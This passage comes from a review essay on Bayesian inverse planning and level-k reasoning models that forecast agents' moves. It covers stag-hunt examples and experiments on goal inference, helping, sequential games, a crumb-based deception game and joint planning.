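Only the third task produced prediction data. Participants watched the agent travel to a marked goal up to four times, and in some conditions it detoured through the same square each time. They then saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through that square, and rated which the agent would take. People expected the detour more strongly after seeing more examples or longer detours. The subgoal model reproduced this pattern. A goal that includes passing through the square has a lower prior probability than a simple one, but it makes a repeated detour much more likely, so it becomes more probable as the examples accumulate. The single-goal model always forecast the direct route.

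The changing-goal model matched people's inferences best but was mediocre at matching their predictions. It explained each detour as a change of goal, so it forecast more arbitrary changes. We can't attribute the difference to the question alone, because the third experiment also used different paths. Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the agents' movements, without using the human judgments. In every experiment, the model that explained the movements best also matched people's judgments best. They suggest that people choose the kind of goal that fits the behaviour they have seen.

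This evidence supports inverse planning as a forecasting method, but it is narrow. The task had one agent with nobody to react to, and people chose between two complete routes, so it was not strictly next-action prediction. All four models forecast by averaging over goals, so the results don't show whether averaging was necessary. The goal list clearly mattered, since models that differed only in their goal lists had correlations of 0.96 and −0.03.

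The choice between goal types also changes a forecast on the grid. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model fitted best when the agent had a 25% chance of picking its goal again after each move. If hunter A does the same, and is equally likely to pick the stag or the hare, the forecast after two steps towards the stag is 0.77 instead of 0.87.

### Two agents that react to each other

*Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2008) extended inverse planning to two agents, red and green, each trying either to approach or to avoid the other. An approaching agent's reward falls as the shortest path between them gets longer, and an avoiding agent's reward rises.

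To plan for red, the modeller needs a policy for green. In one version of the model, red does not represent green's goal and expects green to wander at random. In the other, red represents green's goal and expects green to plan as if red wandered at random. Red reasons at level 1 in the first version and level 2 in the second, with a random walk as level 0. Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum also tested two models that use motion cues and no planning. These models classify an agent that gets closer as approaching and one that gets further away as avoiding.

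Twenty members of the MIT community watched 56 short animations and labelled each agent "approaching", "avoiding" or "can't tell". The animations combined four patterns of movement with seven settings, each shown in two orientations. The settings differed in the gaps in a wall or the length of the paths. Some animations showed identical movements and differed only in the gaps.

People's answers depended on the gaps. When red had an exit behind it but moved towards green, people judged that red was trying to approach green. Without the exit they were unsure, presumably because an agent trying to escape might also have had to go that way. The planning models reproduced this shift. The motion-cue models gave the same answer whatever the layout, because the movements were the same.

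The two planning models made similar predictions for these animations, so the experiment doesn't show whether people assume that agents model each other's goals. In his 2012 thesis, Baker argues that they must, since otherwise nobody could have thoughts such as "he wants me to believe him". This is reasonable as a claim about social thinking in general, but the animations don't test it. Participants also made only inferences and never had to predict a move.

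*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) added goals that refer to another agent's success. A helper's reward is the other agent's expected reward multiplied by a positive number, minus the cost of the helper's own actions. For a hinderer, the number is negative. Twenty adults judged 96 clips of a large agent and a small agent in a maze. The correlation with their judgments was 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for a model built from ten visual cues. The gap was wider for telling helping from hindering, where the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44.

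When the large agent pushed the small one a single step towards a nearby flower, people saw this as help. The inverse-planning model did not count the push as evidence of help, because the small agent was about to reach the flower anyway and a rational helper would have saved the effort. People seem to give credit for good intentions even when the help is pointless.

Helping differs from joint planning. The helper cares about the other agent's reward, but it forecasts what that agent will do and then plans alone.

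### When the true plan is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses on the observer's list only with one another. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), an observer whose list includes the true behaviour, or something close to it, can often identify it after only a few moves. If the list has nothing close, the posterior probabilities still add up to one, and the observer can become confident in a wrong explanation.

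Suppose that A is waiting for B to arrive before going after the stag, and stays put for five turns. The observer considers only two goals, the stag and the hare. A stag hunter steps towards the stag with probability 0.9 and divides the other 0.1 equally among the remaining four moves, so staying has probability 0.025. A hare hunter steps towards the hare with probability 0.7 and towards the stag with probability 0.2, and divides the last 0.1 equally among the remaining three moves, so staying has probability 0.033. Each turn of waiting therefore favours the hare by a ratio of 4 to 3, and after five turns the observer is 81% sure, wrongly, that A wants the hare. The forecast is even worse, because the observer has watched A stay put five times and still gives a sixth stay a probability of about 3%.

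Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that a player's forecasts come arbitrarily close to the true future play if the player gives some probability to every event that really has some. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) showed that the result carries over to stochastic games in which each player has a hidden type, meaning a complete rule of behaviour. Softmax noise alone doesn't satisfy the condition, because it makes a single stay possible but leaves an endless run of stays with probability zero under both hypotheses. Albrecht and colleagues also developed a statistical test that an agent can run during the game to check whether a type on its list describes the other player. Comparing posterior probabilities can't check this, because it shows only which type on the list is the least bad.

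In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the single-goal model fitted best with the noise parameter β at 0.5, while the changing-goal model, with the same planning rule, fitted best with β = 2. Without changes of goal, the only way to explain an agent that turned around was to treat it as erratic. A low fitted β may therefore mean that observers expect mistakes, or that the modeller has left out a hypothesis that observers consider.

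A modeller can leave out the agent's ignorance. In the MIT maze studies, participants heard or could assume that the agents knew the layout. Tauber and Steyvers (2011), in *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, instead told 28 students that an agent knew only what it had seen, and asked them whether it was a cop or a robber in 128 animations. For every student, the model that best predicted the answers accounted for which way the agent had looked and whether a closed door blocked its view. The model in which the agent knew everything did worst. To account for an agent's ignorance, an observer has to list combinations of a goal and a belief, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* does.

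People don't start from a complete list either. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, had 100 people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess which English word they were spelling. The blocks in each scene could spell between 145 and 807 words. The researchers' model takes the letters stacked so far, samples a few words that would complete them, and discards those that would make the builder's moves irrational. If the blocks read "ink", the word "pink" comes to mind, but someone spelling "pink" wouldn't put a "t" on top of the "p".

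On a measure of overlap with people's guesses that runs from 0 to 1, this model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact Bayesian inference over every word scored 0.31, and word completion without inverse planning scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The gaps are small, but the version with only two hypotheses at a time was the most similar to people. An accurate model of human forecasts may need a list of hypotheses as short and incomplete as the observer's, even though a longer list would forecast the agent better.

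Researchers who want a longer list of possible preferences can now use a language model to write it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what the agent might prefer and how likely each action would be under each preference, then uses inverse planning to weigh the proposals.

### Mistakes that softmax does not describe

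Softmax choice treats each mistake as independent. Suppose a hunter walks five steps into a dead end, and each wrong step has a probability of 0.1 under softmax. The detour then has a probability of 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But the hunter may have made only one mistake, not noticing the dead end, and then carried out the plan perfectly. If one hunter in twenty would make that mistake, the detour is 5,000 times as probable as under softmax. An observer who uses softmax will probably conclude that the hunter had a different goal.

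*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses softmax, but acknowledges that softmax can account for deviations that aren't systematic and not for the ways people plan imperfectly.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model with three sources of error. An agent can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and it can slip while carrying out a plan. They tested the model in two experiments, and in both they asked people to infer the agent's goal.

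In the first, an agent moved through a maze to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked once, so an agent that didn't plan ahead could lock itself out. In one scene, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and got stuck. As soon as it opened that door, the 18 people whose answers the researchers analysed recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they knew it would never get there. At that point, the softmax model lowered its probability for the red gem and rated the yellow one, which the agent could still reach, as more likely. A planner that considers every future position would not have wasted the key.

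The second experiment again used lettered blocks, this time with five possible words. An agent spelled "paer" and later corrected it to "pear". The 27 people in the analysis identified "pear" straight away, while the softmax model rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across all the scenes, the full model's correlation with people's judgments was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher than the softmax model's in both. The softmax model was slightly better in the gem maze when the agent took only a few wrong steps and then corrected itself. It also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, which Alanqary and colleagues attributed to the mistakes being only one or two moves long. The softmax model seems adequate when errors are brief, but it seems to do badly when one error shapes everything that follows.

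How an observer explains a mistake probably matters more for forecasting the next move than for inferring the goal, although Alanqary and colleagues didn't collect forecasts. Two observers may agree that a hunter walking into a dead end wants the stag but disagree about what the hunter will do next. An observer who assumes the hunter slipped at random expects the hunter to turn around, while one who assumes a short-sighted plan expects another step in.

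### The cost of more goals and more agents

Each goal on the list needs its own plan. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculate the computation needed for exact inference as the number of goals, times the planning effort allowed per step, times the number of steps. This grows only in proportion to the number of goals, but that number can grow very quickly, since nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell hundreds of words. Baker solved the planning problem for every goal in his mazes, but warned that this would be impossible in realistic settings, where the list may be infinite.

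*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) reduces the observer's planning by assuming that agents plan a little at a time. The observer extends each hypothetical plan only as new moves arrive, so it never computes the rest of a plan that the agent has abandoned. It can also infer the goals of agents that backtrack or fail irreversibly. Alanqary and colleagues used this method to fit their model.

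Each added agent multiplies the computation needed for planning. On a 7 × 7 grid, one hunter has 49 possible positions. Three hunters have 49³, or 117,649, and adding two stags that can move brings the number of states to about 282 million. With five moves each, three hunters also have 125 combinations of moves per turn. The number of hypotheses grows too, because if each of three hunters may be after any of four animals, there are 64 combinations of goals.

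Modellers can avoid that last multiplication by treating the agents as independent. In Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum's model, each agent's moves depend on its own goal, its belief about the other agent's goal and the current positions. With independent priors, the joint posterior splits into a separate calculation for each agent, so three hunters would need 12 goal scores instead of 64. However, the observer then cannot learn about one agent's goal from another agent's choices. If B and C close in on the stag from opposite sides, each hunter's path is evidence only about that hunter, and the calculation does not use the fact that the two paths fit together.

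## Inferring how far an opponent thinks ahead

An observer can put levels of reasoning on the list of hypotheses in place of goals. Bayes' rule needs only a probability for every move under each hypothesis, and a level-k policy supplies one. The observer starts with a probability for each level, P(k), and revises it after every move:

P(k | a₁…aₜ) = P(k | a₁…aₜ₋₁) × πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) / Z

Here πₖ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a level-k player makes the move just seen, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The forecast is the average of the levels' policies, weighted by the probability of each level. Before the first move, the observer knows only how common each level is in the population, so the forecast is the ordinary level-k mixture and is the same for every player. After a few moves, it also reflects how this particular player has moved.

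In the earlier example of the two hunters, with noisy choices (β = 1) and a level 0 that moves at random, hunter B's first step is towards the stag with probability 0.20 at level 0, 0.35 at level 1 and 0.93 at level 2. An observer who considers these three levels equally likely watches B's first step in one hunt, then watches B start a new hunt from the same position.

| B's first steps so far | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Forecast of a step towards the stag in the next hunt |
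|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Stag | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Stag, stag | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Stag, hare | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

After B takes one step towards the stag, level 2 has a weight of 0.33 × 0.93 = 0.31 out of a total of 0.49, so the probability that B is level 2 is 0.63. If B then steps towards the hare, which a level-2 hunter does only 7% of the time, level 1 becomes the most probable. A step towards neither animal would show that B is level 0, because only a level-0 hunter ever takes one.

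The observer learns quickly here because the levels behave differently. But when β = 5, level 1 goes for the stag about 5% of the time and level 2 about 7%, so each hunt provides almost no evidence. An observer who starts with even odds between these two levels needs about three hunts on average to become 90% sure that a level-2 hunter is at level 2 when β = 1, but nearly 600 when β = 5. If hunters make no mistakes, levels 1 and 2 both always choose the hare, so the observer can never tell them apart. This matters little for predicting moves in the same game, since levels that can't be told apart there predict the same moves, but it matters a great deal if the observer wants to use the inferred level in a different game.

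The game also has to give the players a reason to think about each other. *Theory of Mind* (2014), which presents another Bayesian model of players who differ in depth of reasoning, points out that people have no use for the beliefs of someone whose actions can't affect their situation. For example, a hunter after a hare that nobody else wants takes the same route at level 1 as at level 5.

### Adjusting to a partner in a stag hunt

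A player can also make this calculation about a partner during the game and use the answer to choose their own level. In *Game Theory of Mind*, Yoshida, Dolan and Friston (2008) built a model of players who do this and fitted it to people's moves in a stag hunt.

In Yoshida and colleagues' model, a player at level 1, the lowest level of reasoning, assumes that everyone else moves through the maze at random. A player who knows the opponent is at level k does best to play at level k + 1. If both players do this, each has a reason to keep moving to a higher level than the other, so the model gives each player a bound, K, the highest level the player can imagine in anyone else. Someone with K = 3 never plays above level 4, and will mistake a level-6 opponent for one at level 3 or below.

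The model simplifies the player's reasoning in two other ways. The player acts on the single most probable level instead of averaging over the posterior. The player also assumes that the opponent stays at one level throughout, although the player's own level may change after every move. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent could be making inferences too, but modelling that would create a second infinite regress, which would also need a bound.

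The first test of the model was a simulated hunt along a line of 16 positions, with a rabbit at position 4 and a stag at position 12. Neither animal moved, and the stag gave a reward only if both hunters were at or near it. Pairs of low-level hunters ended up at the rabbit and pairs of high-level hunters at the stag. In the two-hunter example, too, noisy choices could lead level 1 to the hare and higher levels to the stag.

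Working out a simulated hunter's level took about 60 moves. Both hunters started at position 1, where the way to the stag leads past the rabbit, so their early moves were consistent with every level. The values of the positions barely changed from level 4 upwards, so it was possible to infer from a hunter's moves that its level was high, but not how high.

In the experiment, six people each played 40 rounds with a computer partner in a grid maze containing one stag and two rabbits. A hunter who caught a rabbit got 10 points. To catch the stag, both hunters had to stand next to it, and each then got 20 points. Hunters lost a point every turn, so catching a rabbit quickly could be worth more than catching the stag after many turns. The stag moved first, then the person, then the computer. Each person played with two versions of the partner. One went after rabbits unless both hunters were already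 close to the stag, which corresponds to level 1. The other chased the stag even when a rabbit was nearby, and Yoshida and colleagues classified it as level 5.

The researchers then used Bayes' rule to compare 16 models of the participants. In eight, a participant always played at the same level, from 1 to 8. In the other eight, a participant inferred the partner's level, with a bound K from 1 to 8, and played one level above it. The models with inference explained the moves better, and the best of them had K = 5. The best fixed-level model put everyone at level 6, which is right against the cooperative partner but far too high against the other one. Yoshida and colleagues estimated that one typical participant played one level above each partner.

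This is good evidence that people adjust to their partner, but weaker evidence that they do so by inferring a level. The fixed-level models could not adapt, so any sensible learning model might have beaten them. A participant could have just noticed that one partner tends to come to the stag and the other doesn't. A simple version of this is what economists call fictitious play, in which a player forecasts an opponent's next choice from how often the opponent has made each choice before. Yoshida and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study by Hampton and colleagues in which a model based on fictitious play explained people's choices better than simple reward learning, but did not include such a model in their own comparison. They also pooled the data from all six people, so the analysis can't show how much the participants differed.

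The estimate K = 5 is much higher than the average levels of 1 to 2 that researchers find in one-shot games. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that one-shot games give people less reason to plan for future interactions. The experiment's design probably contributed too, since one of the partners was at level 5 and players can only show that they can imagine a level-5 partner if they meet one. And if the higher levels act as similarly in the maze as they did on the line, the estimate may show little more than that the players' level was high enough for them to go for the stag.

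Yoshida and colleagues inferred beliefs from the participants' own moves, without asking them what their partner would do next. These inferred beliefs may not match what the participants would have said, because players in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* often failed to act on their own predictions.

Yoshida and colleagues also found a second explanation for cooperative behaviour. In their model, a pair of level-1 hunters can behave exactly like a pair of very high-level ones if their rewards change so that each finds positions that are good for its partner rewarding in themselves. An observer who sees two hunters cooperate from start to finish therefore can't tell whether they are reasoning at a high level or are unselfish. Both explanations predict the same next move as long as the hunters have settled into a pattern. The predictions differ if the partner changes behaviour,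 because a sophisticated selfish hunter adjusts while an unselfish level-1 hunter carries on as before. Yoshida and colleagues add that the equivalence may fail in competitive games, where understanding an opponent's goal leads to very different moves from sharing it.

### Learning about levels within a single game

Lin and Palfrey developed the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model to deal with surprising moves. In it, a player learns about the opponent's level during a single play of the game and responds to all the lower levels at once, whereas a player in *Game Theory of Mind* responds only to the most probable one.

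Suppose a level-2 player in the centipede game starts out believing there is a 40% chance that the opponent is level 0 and a 60% chance that the opponent is level 1. The opponent then passes instead of taking the larger share of the pot. A level-0 player passes half the time. If a level-1 player always passes at this point, the probability that the opponent is level 1 rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%. If a level-1 player would have taken the money, the pass rules out level 1 for the rest of the game. Lin and Palfrey prove that the set of levels a player considers possible never grows as the game goes on.

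These players anticipate what they will learn during the game. A level-2 player deciding whether to pass considers what the opponent's reply would reveal and how to respond to it. In Ho and Su's 2013 model, by contrast, players keep the same beliefs throughout one play of a game and revise them only before the next, when they may also change their own level. That suits an experiment in which people play the same game many times, but an observer who watches one hunt and has to forecast the next step needs a model in which learning happens during the game.

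Lin and Palfrey also prove that in games where players move one at a time and see every move, a player's beliefs about each opponent's level change independently. If hunters A, B and C took turns, nothing B did could change A's opinion of how deeply C thinks. An observer in the previous section who scored each hunter's goal separately had the same limitation.

Because players tend to attribute surprising moves to level 0, players of every level may depart from the equilibrium of the remaining game after a mistake that only a level-0 player would make. The probability of reaching such a position shrinks to zero as the share of level-0 players does, but some of the estimates in the section on level-k put that share at a third.

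The centipede results that Lin and Palfrey cite in favour of their model do not test learning, because the predicted difference comes from how level 0 behaves. To see whether people revise their view of an opponent's depth, researchers have to ask them for predictions repeatedly.

### What people predict in a three-step game

Hedden and Zhang did this in 2002, in *What do you think I think you think?*, with a game that later researchers have often reused. The game has four cells, A to D, and begins in A. At each cell, one player decides whether to stop or move to the next cell. If that player stops, both collect the points shown there. Each player wants as many points as possible and gains nothing from beating the other. The payoffs below come from an example game in Zhang, Hedden and Chia (2012), *Perspective-Taking and Depth of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Sequential-Move Games*.

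| Cell | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Who decides whether to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | Player 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | Player 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | Player 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 | Nobody, the game ends |

An observer has to forecast what Player 2 would do at B. A short-sighted Player 2 compares the 2 points at B with the 4 at C and moves on. A foresighted Player 2 stops at B, expecting that Player 1 would move from C to D to get 4 points instead of 3, which would leave Player 2 with only 1.

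Player 1's best opening move depends on the opponent. Against a short-sighted opponent, Player 1 should move on from A, because the game will reach D, where Player 1 gets 4 points. Against a foresighted opponent, Player 1 should stop at A and take 2 points, because moving on would end the game at B with only 1.

In this game, the short-sighted and foresighted opponents act like level-1 and level-2 players. A level-1 Player 2 assumes Player 1 will choose randomly at C, so she expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 points from moving on and does so, like the short-sighted player. A level-2 Player 2 expects Player 1 to choose sensibly at C, and stops. The match can fail in other games of this type. If B were worth 3 points to Player 2 instead of 2, a level-1 player would stop there, while a short-sighted one would still move on. Psychologists also number the reasoning differently, calling the short-sighted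 player's zeroth-order and the foresighted player's first-order. They say that Player 1 needs second-order reasoning to predict a foresighted opponent.

Hedden and Zhang's participants played as Player 1. In every game they first predicted what the opponent would do at B, then chose whether to move on from A. The opponent, whom they believed to be another student, was either consistently short-sighted or consistently foresighted. On average, participants at first expected a short-sighted opponent and changed their predictions as they saw how the opponent played. But many still expected short-sighted play towards the end of the experiment, even against a foresighted opponent.

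Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether people have trouble looking several steps ahead or trouble imagining an opponent who does. They reanalysed the data on Player 1 from one of the 2002 experiments and had new participants take the part of Player 2. Player 1 had to predict the same decision at B that Player 2 had to make, with the same payoffs. The analysis covered 64 of 85 undergraduates at the University of Michigan, 28 as Player 1 and 36 as Player 2. Zhang and colleagues excluded people who made too many errors in training games or in catch games, where short-sighted and foresighted reasoning lead to the same answer. Including them might well have lowered the proportions who reasoned deeply.

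After 24 training games, each participant played 40 test games. In 32 of these, short-sighted and foresighted reasoning led to different answers. The opponent was a program that always made foresighted moves, with random delays to make it seem human. Zhang and colleagues divided the 32 games into eight sets of four and tracked the share of foresighted answers from set to set.

| | Player 1, predicting the move at B | Player 2, choosing the move at B |
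|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 28 | 36 |
| Began short-sighted, then settled on foresighted answers for good | 43% | 64% |

The two groups gave similar answers in the first two sets. From the third set on, people in the role of Player 2 gave significantly more foresighted answers, and Player 1's share of such answers averaged 0.65 times Player 2's. But the people who settled on foresighted answers did so at about the same point in the experiment in both roles. Response times did not differ between the roles either. Foresighted answers took 9.3 seconds on average and short-sighted ones 7.3.

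The role affected how many people reached the deeper reasoning, but there is no sign that it affected how quickly they did. Only 35 people switched, so the comparison of speed could have missed a moderate difference.

Looking ahead is hard in itself, since over a third of people playing as Player 2 never consistently considered what Player 1 would do at C. But imagining that an opponent looks ahead is harder still. Zhang and colleagues write that people readily anticipate how others will react to them but are less prepared for others to have already anticipated their own reactions.

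A Bayesian observer would have needed far less evidence. Suppose the observer starts out 95% sure that the opponent is short-sighted and allows for a 10% chance of error in each move. Each foresighted move then multiplies the odds that the opponent is foresighted by nine, so the probability rises from 5% to 32% after one such move, 81% after two and 97% after three. In two of the four games in each set, a Player 1 who expects a short-sighted opponent moves on to B and then sees the opponent make the foresighted move. The observer would therefore have changed their mind by the end of the first set, but more than half the people in this role had not settled on foresighted predictions by the end of the eighth.

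People playing as Player 1 received this contradictory feedback twice as often as people who misjudged their own move as Player 2, yet fewer of them switched. Those who didn't switch seem never to have considered a foresighted opponent, rather than considering one and updating slowly. To match human forecasts, a model that infers levels might therefore need to exclude the higher levels entirely for some observers. Giving those levels a lower prior probability wouldn't be enough, because the evidence would soon overcome it.

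The experiment separates predictions from choices unusually well because both concern the same decision. The predictions were shallower than the choices, which seems to contradict Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's results from one-shot games. The difference may lie in what each question draws attention to. In a one-shot game, being asked for a prediction may lead people to study the opponent's payoffs. In the three-step game, however, a person predicting the move at B also has to consider how the opponent will anticipate the predictor's own later choice, a step that the person making the move does not need. Either way, the depth of reasoning behind an observer's forecasts should be estimated separately from the depth behind choices.

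People were better at acting on their predictions here than in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's one-shot games. Zhang and colleagues counted how often the move from A failed to follow from the answer about B. These errors fell from roughly one game in five to one in ten over the experiment and were equally common in the two roles. The two studies' error rates are not directly comparable, because someone choosing at random would be wrong half the time with the two options here and two thirds of the time with the three options in the one-shot games. Still, people seem to use a forecast more reliably when the game unfolds in steps and they have just stated it.

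### Whether people have a fixed level

Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, gave people a version of the three-step game and found much deeper reasoning. Replacing the abstract cells with a concrete military story had no effect. They also made the game strictly competitive, with a single number in each cell that Player 1 wanted to be high and Player 2 wanted to be low. In this version, people made the right choice against a foresighted opponent more than 90% of the time.

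Goodie and colleagues argue that strict competition comes more naturally to people than a game in which both players just look after themselves. The competitive game is also easier to understand, because a player has four numbers to keep in mind instead of eight and can work out what the opponent wants by reversing their own preferences.

Participants may instead have learned within a few rounds to stop every time, without thinking about the opponent. In all 40 critical games of the first two experiments, cells A to D ranked 3, 2, 1, 4 in value to Player 1, with 4 the best. Player 1 would move from C to D, so a foresighted Player 2 would stop at B, and Player 1 should stop at A and keep 3 rather than get 2. A short-sighted Player 2 would move from B to C, because 1 is lower than 2, and Player 1 should then move on from A and end up with 4. The exact payoffs varied from game to game, but the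 correct answer was always to stop. In Hedden and Zhang's test games, the right answer was sometimes to stop and sometimes to move on.

Both explanations may be partly right, and these experiments can't show how much each contributed. Either way, the measured level depends on the payoffs, the format and the amount of practice, as well as on the person. An observer who infers that someone is at level 2 in one game should be cautious about using that level to predict their moves in another.

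Some economists have built this dependence into the theory. In Alaoui and Penta's (2016) model, as Lin and Palfrey describe it, each player weighs the benefit of another step of reasoning against the effort it takes. The benefit depends on what the player believes about the opponent, and the effort depends on the player's ability. Raising the stakes or simplifying the game should then make the same person think further ahead. On this view, how hard a person finds reasoning stays constant, and an observer would have to use that to work out the person's level in each new game.

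Yoshida and colleagues also looked for a stable quantity, and proposed K, the highest level a participant could imagine. Participants' level changed from partner to partner, but K was meant to stay the same. The researchers planned to test whether it does so across games, which the stag hunt alone couldn't show.

If the opponent's behaviour affects how far people think ahead, an opponent who thinks further ahead might lead them to do the same. Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge tested this with the Mod game, which resembles rock-paper-scissors with many more options. In its usual form, players choose a number from 1 to 24 and score by choosing exactly one more than an opponent, with 1 counting as one more than 24.

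The game is well suited to inferring levels because each level usually leads to a different number. Suppose a level-0 player repeats their last choice, and that A last chose 10 and B last chose 3. At level 1, A expects another 3 and chooses 4. At level 2, A expects B to anticipate another 10 and choose 11, so A chooses 12. At level 3, A expects B to be at level 2 and choose 5, so A chooses 6. In the stag hunt, by contrast, several levels often lead to the same move.

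Veltman and colleagues had participants play against software agents that could reason about them, then used Bayesian model selection to estimate the participants' depth of reasoning from their choices. Their conference paper, *Socially smart software agents entice people to use higher-order theory of mind* (2017), reports that the agents led people to reason more deeply. This fits the view that people adjust their level of reasoning to the opponent. But the evidence comes from choices, so it can't establish whether people also came to predict deeper reasoning in others, or whether the extra depth would carry over to a new game.

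### Detectives who know that suspects may mislead them

Recursive inference becomes much harder when the person being observed wants to mislead the observer. Someone planning a misleading action has to predict what an observer will infer from it, and a careful observer has to allow for that planning. Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied both roles in *Leave a trace*, using a game about a stolen snack.

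Two flatmates, A and B, start in different rooms of an apartment. One of them walks to the fridge, takes a snack and walks back, dropping a crumb somewhere along the return path. A detective sees where the crumb fell and judges who took the snack. The researchers' model alternates between suspects and detectives:

- A naive suspect takes a short path.
- A naive detective assumes a naive suspect, simulates the paths that A and B would take, and uses Bayes' rule to judge who probably left the crumb.
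- A sophisticated suspect chooses a path that is fairly short but also makes a naive detective less likely to accuse them.
- A sophisticated detective assumes a sophisticated suspect and applies Bayes' rule to the paths that such a suspect would take.

The cost of a path p to a suspect is

C(p) = w × length(p) + (1 − w) × accusation(p)

where accusation(p) is the probability that a detective one step less sophisticated would blame this suspect if they took the path. A lower w means that the suspect cares more about not being caught and will accept a longer detour. The model turns these costs into probabilities with softmax, and then assumes that the crumb is equally likely to fall anywhere on the way back.

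In the first experiment, 100 people drew paths for the two flatmates in nine apartments. Half had to fetch a snack, and the other half had to steal one, knowing that they would drop crumbs at a point they couldn't control. People drew return paths about two tiles longer when they were stealing, but their paths to the fridge, where no crumbs fell, were about the same length in both conditions. People can evidently plan around what an observer will infer. The model produced the same pattern but exaggerated it, with return paths about four and a half tiles longer. It matched where people's paths went better than a model that chose at random among all possible paths.

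In the second experiment, another 100 people played the detective. They first drew paths as suspects in six of the scenes, which gave them practice at the kind of planning they would later have to infer. They then saw crumbs in 27 scenes and rated on a slider whether A or B had taken the snack. Half were told that someone had fetched a snack, and the other half that a thief had tried to avoid leaving incriminating evidence. Those told about the thief gave ratings about 10 points closer to the midpoint of the slider, which ran 50 points to either side. The recursive model predicts this, because deceptive suspects leave less informative crumbs.

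Simpler models predicted the answers about as well. One, the uniform simulation, gave every path a suspect could take the same probability, however long or incriminating. Another used no simulation, only a weighted sum of four distances, from each flatmate to the fridge and to the crumb. Teo and colleagues also replaced the simulated paths with the ones people had drawn in the first experiment. They then swapped the two sets, using honest paths when detectives had been warned about a thief, and vice versa.

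| Model of the detective | Honest suspects: R | Honest suspects: RMSE | Deceptive suspects: R | Deceptive suspects: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive simulation | 0.97 | 12.5 | 0.93 | 11.8 |
| Uniform simulation | 0.94 | 12.2 | 0.94 | 12.9 |
| Distances only | 0.95 | 10.6 | 0.95 | 6.9 |
| Paths people drew | 0.78 | 25.4 | 0.56 | 26.4 |
| Paths people drew, swapped | 0.56 | 30.8 | 0.76 | 27.5 |

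The distance model had an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to the same judgments they used to score it. But it also did much better than the other models for deceptive suspects on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. For honest suspects, the uniform simulation did best on that measure. Teo and colleagues conclude that several layers of recursion may be too demanding for detectives, who may use simple cues instead.

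The models that used people's drawings were worse overall, probably because people drew a limited variety of paths and avoided zigzags, which left many crumb positions with no path through them. Detectives who had been warned about a thief still gave answers that correlated more closely with the honest paths than with the deceptive ones, although the RMSE was about the same. They may have read the crumbs as though the suspect had been honest, then moved the slider towards the middle because they had been told not to trust the evidence. This would make them less certain without requiring them to work out what a thief would do.

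The scenes were not designed to rule that out. A crumb close to A's room usually points to A under every model, and Teo and colleagues suggest changing the layout to make distance a less reliable clue. They also suggest raising the stakes, which might lead detectives to reason more carefully, much as Alaoui and Penta's theory would predict. The ratings concern a past action, so the experiment doesn't show how a detective would forecast a suspect's next step. But its two halves differ in the same direction as the two roles in the three-step game. People took an observer's reasoning into account when planning their own moves, and did so much less clearly when explaining someone else's.

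## Joint planning: what is missing when every agent plans alone

An agent that plans alone, whether a level-k hunter or a helper, has to forecast what the others will do. Joint planning removes the need for this forecast. The modeller imagines a single planner who controls both hunters, chooses the pair of moves that is best for them together, and gives each hunter its move.

### One planner for two hunters

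On each turn the planner collects A's reward plus B's. It chooses among pairs of moves, so with five moves per hunter it has 25 options. The value of the pair (a, b) in state s is

Q_J(s, a, b) = Σ T(s′ | s, a, b) × [ R_A + R_B + γ × max Q_J(s′, a′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states and the maximum over all the pairs of moves available there. This is the recursion for a single agent with a pair of moves in place of one move, so it needs no level 0.

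Softmax choice turns these values into a probability for each pair:

π_J(a, b | s) = exp(βQ_J(s, a, b)) / Σ exp(βQ_J(s, a′, b′))

Each hunter controls only one of the two moves. To forecast A's move, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it:

π_A(a | s) = Σ π_J(a, b | s), with the sum over b

In *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016) use these equations but multiply one player's reward by a weight w and the other's by 1 − w, so the planner can favour one player. At w = 0.5 the weighted reward is half the total, so it ranks the pairs of moves in the same order as the total does.

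In the two-hunter game, the hunters get 20 points between them if both go for the stag, 2 if both go for hares and 1 if they split up. At β = 0.1, which is low enough for mistakes to show, the pair (stag, stag) has probability 0.68 and each mismatched pair 0.10, so A steps towards the stag with probability 0.78. At β = 1, that probability is above 0.999. A level-1 hunter with the same β, who expects its partner to move at random, goes for the stag only 35% of the time.

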